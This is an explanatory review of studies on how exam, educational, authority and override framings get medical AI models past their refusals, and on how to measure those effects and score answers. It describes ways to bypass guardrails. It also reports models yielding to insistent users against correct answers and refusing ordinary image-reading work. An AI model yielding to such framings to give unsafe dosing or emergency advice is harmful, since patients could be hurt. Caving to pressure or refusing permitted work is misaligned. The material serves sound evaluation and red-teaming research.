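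A user can also hide that a request is medical instead of justifying it. *Directing Generalist Vision-Language Models to Interpret Medical Images Across Populations*, a 2024 workshop study, tested this on GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision with skin lesions, chest X-rays and tissue samples. The researchers concluded that rephrasing the task as a non-medical one easily bypassed both models' guardrails. Their abstract gives accuracy figures but no refusal rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. They also point out that users can change a model's behaviour without meaning to, and someone who turns a scan into a puzzle may just be playing with the software.

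In most of these studies the framing was largely true, since the work was research and no patient's care depended on the answers. But accuracy figures obtained this way can mislead others who use them, because they describe a model that has been told the stakes are low. A patient who uploads the same image with a plain question may get a refusal or a hedged answer instead. Anyone relying on such a figure should look up the full prompts, which researchers often print only in an appendix.

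### An exam framing that left 120 refusals

In one study, GPT-4V refused many questions despite the exam framing in its prompt. A team led by Chad Klochko at Henry Ford Health gave the model retired questions from a US exam for trainee radiologists, using five different prompts that all described the questions as part of an exam. RSNA's *Vision-based ChatGPT Shows Deficits Interpreting Radiologic Images* reports that the model declined 120 questions under one of these prompts, most of which contained an image. It answered 183 of the other 265 correctly.

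The figures of 120 and 265 add up to 385, which does not quite match the size of the exam. HCPLive's *ChatGPT-4 Vision Outperforms Radiology Test Questions Over Image-Based Ones* gives a total of 386 questions, 189 with images and 197 without, and 377 after the team removed nine duplicates. The most likely explanation is that the team ran this prompt on the full set, including duplicates, and that one question was left out. The discrepancy has little effect on the refusal rate, which is between 31% and 32% whether the total is 377, 385 or 386.

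The rate for image questions alone was probably higher. If "most" means at least 61 of the 120 declined questions, GPT-4V declined at least 32% of the 189 questions with images. If all 120 had images, it declined 63%.

Klochko said the team had not seen the model decline questions in its initial exploration. The researchers scored all 377 questions under the original prompt, which also mentioned an exam. Both the run with no reported refusals and the run with 120 therefore used an exam framing. The wording differed slightly between the two, and the model may also have changed, since the study lasted from September 2023 to March 2024. When Huppertz and colleagues resubmitted 20 of their images after 90 days, they similarly found GPT-4V less likely to respond adequately.

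The study shows that an exam framing does not guarantee answers, and that its effect on one model cannot be assumed to carry over to another. Buskila's finding that an exam framing increased compliance came from MedGemma, with text-only questions. The study does not show whether mentioning an exam reduced GPT-4V's refusals, because every prompt mentioned one. Without it, GPT-4V might have refused even more.

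### Framing in a benchmark of newer models

Researchers continued this practice with models newer than GPT-4V. *DrVD-Bench* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 7,789 image-question pairs covering CT, MRI, ultrasound, X-rays and tissue slides. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3. The researchers state that they framed all prompts as educational to ensure that models complied, especially recent ones that might reject clinical questions. They do not report refusal rates or results without the framing.

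The scoring would have hidden any refusals. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers marked a response wrong if they could not extract a valid option from it. On the very easy task of naming the type of scan, o1 was right for 78% of MRI images, while GPT-4o and o3 were right for 100%. Despite the educational framing, some of o1's misses may have been refusals or badly formatted answers.

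The appendix allows a rough, unintended comparison of prompts with and without the educational framing. Zhou and colleagues say they framed every prompt as educational, but two of the prompts they print do not mention education. One presents four questions about an image at once, and the other presents them over successive turns and assigns the model an expert role. They tested five models with these prompts on 487 images, and also asked the same kinds of question separately with the educational framing.

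The educational framing was probably unnecessary for these five models. When the four questions were presented at once without an educational purpose, all five models correctly named the type of scan for 99% of the images. An outright refusal would have counted as wrong, so the models refused at most about 1% of these requests. There is also no sign that they named the scan but declined to give a diagnosis, since each model's diagnostic score was at least as high without the framing as with it.

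Results varied more with the successive-turn prompt. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 again named the scan type correctly 99% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 92% and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, to 85%. The scan type was the first question in the sequence, so mistakes in earlier answers cannot explain the drop, but refusals or faulty formatting could. The researchers say they framed all the prompts. If they did, and the printed prompts are incomplete, the comparison includes no unframed prompt.

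The urology test by Yudovich and colleagues and the dental test by Saravi and colleagues also suggest that models now rarely refuse to read ordinary medical images, although Gemini's consumer website was an exception and the dental test used a role framing throughout. Researchers adopted this kind of framing to get past GPT-4V's refusals and may now keep it in their prompts mostly out of habit.

### Telling a model to disregard ethics

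None of these imaging studies reports the effect of telling a model to disregard ethical considerations. Huppertz, Dehdab, Wan, Zhou and their colleagues all published their prompts, and coverage of the radiology exam study included the prompts used there. These prompts use repetition, roles and stated purposes, and none contains that instruction.

Ferber and colleagues rewrote their system prompt specifically to overcome refusals. Their article describes the hypothetical framing and the sample responses but does not mention an instruction to ignore ethics. The complete prompts are in the supplementary tables, and in the earlier preprint they refer readers to an appendix. Even if those prompts include such an instruction, the study could not show its effect, because it did not test that instruction without the other changes.

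Results from prompts that give the model a reason to answer are weak evidence about instructions to disregard ethics, because those instructions give no reason to comply. The closest measurement is still Buskila's test of two orders given to MedGemma without any justification. That test used no images, and neither order mentioned ethics.

To fill this gap with a current model, researchers will first need requests that it refuses, and ordinary scans may not supply enough. At the refusal rate Saravi and colleagues found for GPT-5.4, sending it each of their dental X-rays once would yield only about 19 refusals, many of them probably just expressions of uncertainty. A useful test of an override instruction would therefore have to include requests that are harmful in themselves, such as help with insurance fraud.

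## Comparing framings under controlled conditions

Measuring the effect of a framing requires sending the same requests with and without it and keeping everything else the same. The imaging studies of GPT-4V were not designed to do this, but Buskila did it in July 2026 in a text-only experiment on the 4B version of MedGemma. Two kinds of framing had clear average effects, but these averages are a poor guide to how the model would respond to any particular request.

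### What makes two compliance rates comparable

Two attack success rates can look comparable when they measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. One team reported that its own method worked on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. The team had sampled 392 responses to each request with its own method and scored the most promising one, but had sampled only one response with the rival method.

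If a model complies with a request with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

A request that the model answers 1% of the time has a 98% chance of being answered at least once in 392 tries. Even three tries raise the chance of an answer from 30% to 66% when $p = 0.3$. A tester who sends the plain question once and the framed question three times, and counts any answer as a success, would therefore see a 36-point difference even if the framing had no effect.

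Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes output very random, and 83% of the requests got at least one response judged a success. The researchers who wrote the requests had reported 31% with one response per request, but they used a different judge.

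The definition of success has to stay the same across conditions, and every request has to be one the model should decline. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests from the same set that supposedly violated OpenAI's policy on political activities. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

Unlike many other comparisons, a test of framings can use the same question in every condition. Each question then serves as its own control, so it doesn't matter that models answer some questions more readily than others.

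### The MedGemma experiment

Buskila chose five behaviours that Google's documentation for MedGemma rules out: stating a specific drug dose, giving a definitive diagnosis, prescribing a treatment, saying whether two drugs are safe together, and advising that a patient can skip emergency care. A program generated 50 questions for each behaviour by filling templates from lists of drugs, conditions and symptoms.

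MedGemma received every question in six conditions: the plain question as a control, the question repeated three times in one message, an exam framing, an authority framing and two different override instructions. Three runs of each combination gave 5 × 50 × 6 × 3 = 4,500 answers. The model used its default sampling settings, so its answers could vary between runs as they would in an ordinary app. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, a hedge or compliance. Two other automatic judges gave much lower compliance rates, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute compliance rates.

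MedGemma complied with 29.0% of the plain questions. The rate was 53.1% with the exam framing, 43.7% with the authority framing, 37.3% with repetition, and 32.7% and 32.1% with the two override instructions. The 95% interval for the increase over the plain questions was 19 to 29 percentage points for the exam framing and 8 to 20 points for the authority framing.

To test significance, Buskila reduced the three runs of each question to a majority result and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If a framing has no effect, about the same number of questions should change in each direction. Under the exam framing, 69 of the 250 questions changed to compliance and two away from it. The effects of authority and repetition were also significant, but those of the override instructions were not.

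On average, 89.8% of the three answers to each prompt matched the most common label. A unanimous set scores 100% and a two-to-one split scores 67%, so roughly three sets in ten must have included an answer that differed from the others. With only one run per condition, some of these random differences would have looked like effects of the framing.

The intervals are probably still too narrow, because Buskila allowed for the repeated use of each question but treated different questions as independent, even when they asked about the same symptoms in different words. The 50 diagnosis questions drew on at most 13 sets of symptoms, and the 50 interaction questions drew on at most 15 pairs of drugs.

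### What the average hides

The table gives the share of answers that counted as compliance. Each cell for a single behaviour covers about 150 answers.

| Guarded behaviour | Plain question | Repetition | Override (ignore knowledge) | Override (demand an answer) | Exam framing | Authority framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 33% | 49% | 52% | 48% | 84% | 59% |
| Dosage | 17% | 36% | 18% | 19% | 71% | 36% |
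| Treatment | 5% | 12% | 3% | 4% | 18% | 47% |
| Emergency | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 25% |
| Drug interactions | 87% | 90% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 51% |
| All five | 29% | 37% | 33% | 32% | 53% | 44% |

The exam framing raised compliance by 24 points on average. Nearly all of that increase came from diagnosis and dosage, where compliance rose by more than 50 points. The framing had no visible effect on emergency advice. It could have added at most 13 points for drug interactions, because MedGemma already gave a verdict on 87% of the plain questions.

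The authority framing was the only condition that raised unsafe emergency advice, from 2% to 25%, and it raised treatment recommendations from 5% to 47%. But it lowered the rate of verdicts on drug interactions from 87% to 51%, which pulled its average down. Without the interaction questions, the average effect is 29 points for the exam framing and 28 for the authority framing. The exam framing's lead therefore comes from the interaction questions, where MedGemma usually gave a verdict even at baseline. For a model that advises patients whether to go to hospital, the authority framing is the greater concern.

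The 37-point drop in interaction verdicts may partly reflect a change in what counted as compliance, rather than greater caution by the model. In the authority condition, an answer counted as compliance only if the model endorsed the doctor's supposed advice that a dangerous combination was safe. If the model contradicted the doctor and called the combination unsafe, it still gave a verdict. That verdict would have counted as compliance after a plain question, but the judge may have classified it differently here. Recoding the answers by whether they contain any verdict, safe or unsafe, would show whether this contributed to the drop.

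The ranking of two models can also change from one set of questions to another. In *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*, Corbeil, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested text models separately on questions from patients and requests from clinicians, and had a judge rate the answers from 1 (a strict refusal) to 5 (the most harmful). Med42, a medical version of the open model Llama 3, scored better than the original on the patients' questions (2.0 against 2.2) but worse on the clinicians' requests (1.82 against 1.57), a difference that a combined score would have hidden. Because the two sets contain different requests, the results do not show how a model's answer changes when the same request comes from a clinician instead of a patient.

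### Whether override instructions do anything

One of the two override instructions raised MedGemma's compliance on diagnosis from 33% to 52%, and the other raised it to 48%. On the other four behaviours, compliance changed by at most about three points in either direction, so nearly all of the small average effect comes from diagnosis. Buskila concludes that the instructions are essentially inert against MedGemma, which is a fair description of those four behaviours but not of diagnosis.

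The statistical evidence is also less clear than the paired test suggests. A logistic regression on the individual answers, which Buskila reports in an appendix, gives $p = 0.011$ for one instruction and $p = 0.034$ for the other. Both would stay below 0.05 after the correction for multiple comparisons that Buskila applied to the paired tests. The two methods probably disagree because the paired test uses majority votes. If MedGemma never answered a question without an override instruction but answered it in one run of three with the instruction, the majority result is a refusal both times and the paired test registers no change. But the regression assumes that an instruction multiplies the odds of compliance by the same factor for every behaviour, and the table shows that it didn't.

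For diagnosis alone, the published 95% intervals for the plain question (26% to 41%) and the stronger override instruction (44% to 60%) don't overlap. But they were calculated as if the 150 answers in each cell were independent, when there were only 50 questions. Counting each question once would widen the intervals to roughly 22% to 47% and 39% to 65%, which do overlap. A paired test on the 50 diagnosis questions would be more sensitive, but the paper doesn't include one. Diagnosis is also the most striking of five results, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

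Even if the increase is real, the order to ignore knowledge may not have caused it. Simply repeating the question raised compliance on diagnosis to 49%, about as much as either override instruction did. MedGemma's refusals to diagnose may have been weak enough that almost any added emphasis would turn some of them into compliance. This evidence suggests that override instructions are a weak framing but can still increase compliance where refusals are already unreliable.

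The other framings' measured effects also change when they are compared with repetition instead of the plain question. The exam framing is still 35 points ahead on both diagnosis and dosage. The authority framing no longer has an effect on dosage, because it and repetition both produced 36% compliance, but its effects on treatment and emergency advice remain large.

The experiment tested one small model on one computer setup, using English questions built from templates. It used no images, although MedGemma accepts them. The size of the effects may be quite different with a larger model, or when a patient describes symptoms in a long, untidy message.

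### When neutral rewording changes refusals

Repetition is only a rough control, since a user who asks three times may seem insistent. A better control changes the wording without adding pressure, a purpose or a speaker. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of questions about medical images in this way to find out how much a model's measured accuracy depends on the prompt.

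The study compared two general models, Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA, with their medical versions, MedGemma 4B and LLaVA-Med. The tasks were to detect brain tumours on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays, skin cancer on close-up photographs and breast cancer on tissue slides. Each task had one set of 100 images, half of them showing the disease, which was used throughout. Each model was asked about every image in six ways, each with and without an instruction to answer in one word, for a total of 19,200 answers.

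On the chest X-rays, with the one-word instruction, Gemma's refusal rate depended heavily on the question:

| How the question was put | Gemma refused |
|---|---|
| Whether the image is normal | 0% |
| Whether the image is abnormal | 10% |
| Multiple choice, pneumonia listed first | 6% |
| Multiple choice, pneumonia listed second | 1% |
| Whether pneumonia is present, with a list of signs to consider | 45% |
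| Whether pneumonia is present | 84% |

The range from 0% to 84% slightly overstates the effect of wording alone, because asking whether an image is normal differs somewhat from asking about pneumonia. But the last four versions are all about pneumonia, and their refusal rates still ranged from 1% to 84%. McLaughlin and colleagues always used the model's most probable output, so random sampling cannot explain the difference.

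GPT-5.1 classified the answers, and any that it could not clearly read as yes or no counted as refusals. A reply of "possibly" to a prompt asking for one word would therefore count as a refusal. Some of the 84% may be hedges like this, which would make the result less relevant to safety rules, though it would still be a problem for a tester who uses the same definition.

The instruction to answer in one word had opposite effects on the two related models. When the models were asked only whether pneumonia was present, removing the instruction lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 84% to 0% and raised MedGemma's from 1% to 100%. Comparing the two models only with the instruction would therefore suggest that medical training had removed the refusals, while comparing them only without it would suggest that medical training had caused them. LLaVA behaved like MedGemma, refusing none of these questions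 with the instruction and all of them without it.

These changes are larger than any effect Buskila found. They came from different tasks and model inputs, so they don't prove that the exam framing worked only because it changed the wording, but a test with one framed wording and one plain wording can't rule this out. The test needs several neutral rewordings to measure how much the refusal rate varies when nothing relevant has changed. It should also use the same response format in every condition, because even a harmless length limit can suppress or produce refusals.

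Larger models may be less sensitive to prompt wording. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), nine further variations of the prompt did not close the accuracy gap between typical and anatomically unusual images for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Llama 4 Maverick. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether rewording the prompt changes these models' refusals.

### Separating authority from the claim it supports

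The authority framing in the MedGemma experiment combined an unsafe claim, its attribution to a doctor and a request to agree. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Basu and colleagues (2026) isolated the attribution by changing only the claim's source.

The researchers asked MedGemma and LLaVA-Med questions about scans and recorded each model's answer and explanation. They then used GPT-4o-mini to alter one clinical detail in the explanation, usually so that it supported a different answer. They gave the altered text back to the medical model with the image and the question. They labelled the text as evidence with no named source, a senior radiologist's note, a medical student's note or the model's own earlier finding.

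MedGemma changed its answer in 46.9% of cases when the text had no named source, 46.1% when it came from a senior radiologist and 42.5% when it came from a student. For LLaVA-Med the rates were 38.0%, 26.8% and 25.3%. A control paraphrase of each model's explanation, with no clinical change, altered only 2.8% of MedGemma's answers and 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's.

Naming a senior radiologist thus made neither model more likely to accept the text than naming nobody. MedGemma accepted the text slightly less often when it was attributed to the student than to the radiologist, a statistically significant difference. Most of the effect came from the altered content. Much of the authority effect that Buskila found could likewise have come from the unsafe claim or the request to agree with it, rather than from the doctor. This is only suggestive, because Bhowal and colleagues measured changes in answers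 to mostly yes-or-no questions, not refusals.

### Results across several models

A framing can work on one model and fail or backfire on another. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 19,200 conversations with MedGemma-4B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each conversation began with one of 400 yes-or-no questions about a CT, MRI or X-ray image. If the model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite answer for up to ten messages. In half of the conversations, the user also attached a crude fake prescription that supported the wrong answer.

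When the user argued without claiming authority, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 60% of its correct answers. It abandoned 78% when the user cited radiologists, but only 49% when the user cited a neighbour, then a nurse, then a doctor. For the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 48% with no authority, 91% with radiologists and 75% with the neighbour, nurse and doctor. Each level of authority had only one script, so wording may explain some of the differences.

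The experiment also included something close to a purpose framing. One version of the system prompt stated that all documents were synthetic and that no answer would affect a real patient. The researchers had added this statement only to prevent refusals, but it also reduced the share of correct answers that Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned when the user cited radiologists, from 77.8% to 47.3%. In the paired comparison, the model abandoned its correct answer on 85 questions only when the statement was absent, and on none only when it was present. With the same user script, the statement raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 91.1% to 98.1%. MedGemma abandoned at least 97% of its correct answers in every condition, which left almost no room for a difference.

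Ahmed and colleagues also checked how consistently the models answered without any pressure. They sent each opening question six times, in separate conversations. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same answer all six times for only about half of the questions. The fake prescription had one significant effect on this model, which was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the questions with inconsistent answers. The main effects on the two larger Qwen models remained significant after the same exclusion.

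This experiment could not show how framings affect refusals. Both versions of the system prompt assigned the model a radiologist's role and told it not to decline, and fewer than 1% of the conversations contained a reply without a usable answer.

The widest comparison of how framings affect refusals used text models and general harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests, each in five versions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 18.1% of those with either an academic or a hypothetical framing, although the hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2-7B. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered average compliance to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered it to 13.2%. Compliance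 changed significantly in 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing.

The academic result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large exam effect in MedGemma, because the requests differ. A study purpose is a plausible reason to discuss a diagnosis, but a much weaker reason to help with something harmful in itself.

Nayan and colleagues measured background noise by repeatedly sending 120 harmless requests with identical wording, and compliance changed by less than one percentage point. This may understate the noise in the main test, because a model is unlikely to refuse a harmless request, whereas a borderline request can be answered on one run and refused on the next. Testers should therefore repeat the requests that the model sometimes declines.

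### A design for testing images

A study of refusals on medical images could combine Buskila's separate results for each behaviour with the controls from the other experiments. The tester would keep each image and request together as one item and send it in several neutral wordings and several wordings of each framing, with repeated runs of every one. For a guarded behaviour $g$ with $n_g$ items, the effect of a framing is

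$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g}\left(\bar{y}_i^{F}-\bar{y}_i^{N}\right),$$

where $\bar{y}_i^{F}$ is the share of framed runs in which the model complied with item $i$, and $\bar{y}_i^{N}$ is the share of neutral runs.

The tester should also compare the wordings with one another. Suppose that a framing does nothing and that wordings differ only by chance. With one framed and one neutral wording, the framed one will still have the higher compliance rate about half the time, however many items there are. With four of each, the chance that all four framed wordings come out above all four neutral ones is

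$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{1}{70} \approx 1.4\%.$$

Each framing also needs a control that lacks the element being tested but is otherwise similar. For an authority framing, the control would be the same claim with no source. For a role framing, it could be a sentence of similar length about the user that has no bearing on medical competence. For an override instruction, it could be an equally forceful instruction about something irrelevant, such as the layout of the answer.

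A study could test five behaviours with 50 items each, under four framings and a neutral condition. With four wordings of each condition and three runs, it would produce 15,000 answers. Matched controls would add more, but McLaughlin and colleagues collected 19,200 answers from small open models, so a study of this size is practical.

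## Scoring the answers: refusal, compliance, accuracy and harm

An attack success rate is a single number, but a tester may want to know four things about each response: whether the model answered, whether it broke its rule, whether the answer was correct, and whether it could hurt someone. Knowing one of these doesn't tell the tester the others. In the table, the first two responses come from Buskila's MedGemma experiment and the last two are hypothetical.

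| Answer | Answered? | Broke its rule? | Right? | Could it hurt someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that a blood thinner and a common painkiller are generally unsafe together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
| States a dose of a blood thinner for an infant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, severely |
| Misses a pneumothorax, in a product whose operator allows image reading | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Declines to discuss chest pain and does not send the user to hospital | No | No | Not applicable | Yes, through delay |

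The first two answers count equally towards an attack success rate, and the last two don't count. Buskila acknowledges this and describes the rate as a measure of conformance with policy, not of harm.

### Three ways to read an answer

Few researchers can read thousands of answers by hand, so most automate the scoring. The simplest method is to search for keywords. In *CARES*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2024) told medical VLMs to hide a condition visible in an image, to exaggerate it, or to recommend the wrong follow-up. They counted a refusal when the response contained a word such as "sorry" or "apologize", and a successful attack when the model answered normally.

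This method checks only whether an answer contains an apology, so it can count an attack as successful even when the model didn't follow the instruction. Med-Flamingo's answers never contained an apology, so every attack on it counted as a success. But its accuracy fell by only 6.6 percentage points, to 22.5%. If it had hidden or exaggerated the findings every time, it should have lost most of its correct answers, so in many cases it probably didn't follow the instruction.

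A program can also search for the forbidden content itself. Buskila's pattern-matching judge looked for refusal phrases and for patterns such as a number followed by a dose unit. Anyone can inspect such rules, but the rules can't distinguish advice the model endorses from advice it only quotes.

A language-model judge can take context into account. Buskila's main judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss:20b, followed a written rubric that distinguished between endorsing a doctor's supposed advice and only repeating it.

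The third judge was a smaller model trained for textual entailment, which means deciding whether one text implies another. It checked whether each answer implied that the assistant had given the prohibited advice. It labeled 40 to 50% of answers as hedges, compared with 4.6% for the language-model judge. The table shows how often each judge found compliance.

| Condition | Language model | Pattern matching | Entailment |
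|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 29.0% | 12.9% | 6.0% |
| Override (demand an answer) | 32.1% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Override (ignore knowledge) | 32.7% | 20.9% | 3.1% |
| Repetition | 37.3% | 16.9% | 4.3% |
| Authority framing | 43.7% | 7.5% | 10.8% |
| Exam framing | 53.1% | 33.3% | 9.9% |

### How much the judges agree

All three judges gave the same label to only 36.1% of the answers. Even this overstates their agreement, because judges who label answers at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two judges:

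$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Suppose two judges each label 90% of answers as refusals. They would agree on 82% by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so if they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33.

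Real evaluations show the same gap. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health chatbots, a language model's harm ratings matched human experts' verdicts in 78 to 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more judges, and it was 0.26 for Buskila's three. Together with the 36.1% figure, this implies that two judges agreed on between 51 and 57% of answers on average. The language-model and pattern-matching judges agreed most, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. Each had a kappa of 0.22 or 0.23 with the entailment judge.

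Human raters agree with one another more than these judges do, but not perfectly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians who marked clinical answers for correctness had an average kappa of 0.61. A low kappa doesn't show which judge is wrong. Buskila compared the judges with one another rather than with human labels, so the true compliance rate could be near any of the three figures or none of them.

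### Whether the ranking of framings survives

Buskila is only partly right that the choice of judge affects the overall level of compliance but not the ranking of the framings. The six conditions form 15 pairs, and only four of those pairs have the same order under all three judges. In those four, the exam framing ranks above the plain question, repetition and each of the two override instructions.

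The authority framing ranks second under the language-model judge, last under pattern matching and first under entailment. The instruction to ignore knowledge ranks second under pattern matching, 8 points above the plain question, but last under entailment. The effect of the authority framing therefore depends heavily on the judge, as does the conclusion that override instructions do little. The exam framing's effect is well supported, though its size ranges from 4 to 24 points.

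Buskila warned that pattern matching might overcount compliance under the authority framing, because the user's message already contains the unsafe advice and the model may repeat it. But the pattern-matching judge gave the framing its lowest score, so some other problem must have affected the result. It may have missed answers that endorsed the advice by agreeing with the doctor but contained no text that matched a pattern.

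Chouldechova and colleagues describe mathematically how a judge's errors distort a success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

$$m = t\alpha + u(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge has $t = 0.90$ and $u = 0.30$ on the first model, and $t = 0.76$ and $u = 0.16$ on the second.

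The same formula applies to framings. If a judge has the same error rates under two framings, the measured difference between them is $(t-u)$ times the true difference. If the judge is also better than chance, this shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it. Buskila's rankings did reverse, so at least one judge's errors probably varied with the framing, or with the behaviours that each framing affected most. For example, pattern matching may detect doses, which the exam framing elicited, better than an endorsement of staying at home.

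A tester can estimate $t$ and $u$ by having clinicians label a sample of answers from every framing, then recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{m-u}{t-u}.$$

The sample has to include answers from every condition, because a judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on responses to many kinds of attack and found that some came close to random guessing, depending on the attack and the model. Averaging several judges did not solve this. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, views combining judges more favourably and cites a panel of three models that reached 0.90 agreement with experts on answers about lung cancer care. That panel had a detailed rubric and rated ordinary clinical material, which may explain its better performance.

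The most useful medical check comes from *TAF-MED* (2026), in which two physicians labelled 1,200 responses as safe, unsafe or "leaky", a middle category. GPT-4o matched their agreed labels 94.3% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is defined below, was 0.98 for safe responses, 0.95 for unsafe ones and only 0.58 for leaky ones. The physicians also found the leaky category hardest, and 73% of their disagreements involved it. Testers who can get only a little human labelling should therefore use it on leaky responses.

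Clinicians' standards differ too. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians rated 50 answers with an agreement (kappa) of 0.47, and all four language-model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

### Whether refusals count as errors

Refusals also affect accuracy figures, and researchers handle them in different ways. Many report F1, which combines precision, the share of positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that the model finds. If $TP$ is the number of cases correctly found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed cases, then

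$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}.$$

Gemma refused to answer the one-word pneumonia question for 84 of 100 chest X-rays. McLaughlin and colleagues counted 15 right answers and one wrong answer for the rest. Gemma's F1 was 93 out of 100 on the images it answered, but 15 when refusals counted against it.

The second figure depends on how refusals are counted. An F1 of 93 with one error means that seven of the 15 correct answers were pneumonia cases, since $14/15 = 0.93$. The published score of 15 matches this F1 multiplied by the share of images answered ($0.93 \times 0.16$). Counting each of the 84 refusals as a false alarm or a missed case gives 14. Counting refused pneumonia cases as missed, but not refused normal images as false alarms, gives 24 or 25.

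It is clearer to report two numbers. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases a system handles automatically and selective accuracy as its accuracy on those cases. If $a_i$ is 1 when the model answers case $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is 1 when its answer is correct, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

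Coverage multiplied by selective accuracy gives the share of all cases that the model answers correctly. For Gemma, coverage was 16% and selective accuracy was 94%, so the model answered 15% of all cases correctly.

These numbers also help in judging whether a refusal is worth overcoming. On the four versions of the pneumonia question where Gemma gave answers for at least 90 images, 53 to 60% of its answers were right. Its accuracy was 75% when it answered for 55 images and 94% when it answered for 16, so it may have been declining the harder images. The multiple-choice version that listed pneumonia first produced 78 more answers than the version Gemma refused most, with 41 more right answers and 37 more wrong ones. Half the images in the set were pneumonia cases, so the extra answers were little more accurate than random guesses.

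MedGemma showed the opposite pattern. Averaged over all four diseases, the one-word instruction cut its refusals from 38% to 1%. The share of correct answers rose from 36% to 68%, while the share of wrong ones rose only from 27% to 32%. MedGemma seems to have been refusing many images it could classify, although the instruction may also have changed some of its other answers. Evaluators therefore have to measure the value of answers that replace refusals separately for each model.

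Other studies apply one rule throughout. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese licensing exams, counts every refusal as an error so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. This penalises a model even for correctly saying that the image is missing when the researchers have removed it. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) excludes non-answers from its main figures. Counting them as errors lowers the accuracy of its text-only control model from 55.3% to 49.8% overall, and from 46.1% to 29.5% on one group of questions. The control apparently left more than a third of that group unanswered.

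The choice matters less when refusals are rare. *HealMed* (2026) asked models open-ended medical questions in nine languages, and GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time while Gemini 3 Flash never refused. That study counted an answer as a refusal only if it explicitly refused and gave no substantive information, whereas McLaughlin and colleagues counted any answer they couldn't match to a label.

### What an answer is worth after a refusal

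Most of the diagnoses that Huppertz and colleagues eventually got from GPT-4V were wrong, even with clinical context. Without context, GPT-4V first refused 89 of the 206 readings and got only 17 of the 206 right. The published figures don't separate the readings it first refused from the others, but at least 72 of those 89 ended in a wrong diagnosis, even if all 17 correct readings were among them.

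The radiologists also counted 258 fabricated findings in the 412 responses, 142 without context and 116 with it. Most were possible for that type of image, such as an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray, but 33 were impossible. GPT-4V read one normal CT image as an X-ray of a foot and diagnosed a bunion.

These errors were hard to detect from GPT-4V's explanations. In 92.7% of the readings with context, the radiologists judged that the finding it cited could plausibly support its diagnosis. Its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10, was not significantly related to whether it was right. Context improved accuracy partly by supplying the diagnosis, since GPT-4V usually misread normal images that came with a sick patient's history.

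Huppertz and colleagues also found that hedging had some value. When they asked for other plausible diagnoses after the first one, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the conversation for 63.6% of the readings with context, more than twice as often as it was the first diagnosis given. Forcing a model to choose one diagnosis turns a hedged answer into a compliant one, but can exclude the correct diagnosis.

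In the skin study by Wan and colleagues, role framing got ChatGPT-4 to answer directly, but its accuracy was similarly modest. It identified 48% of the images correctly when choosing among three diagnoses, where guessing would give about 33%. An ordinary image classifier trained on the same collection reached roughly 78%.

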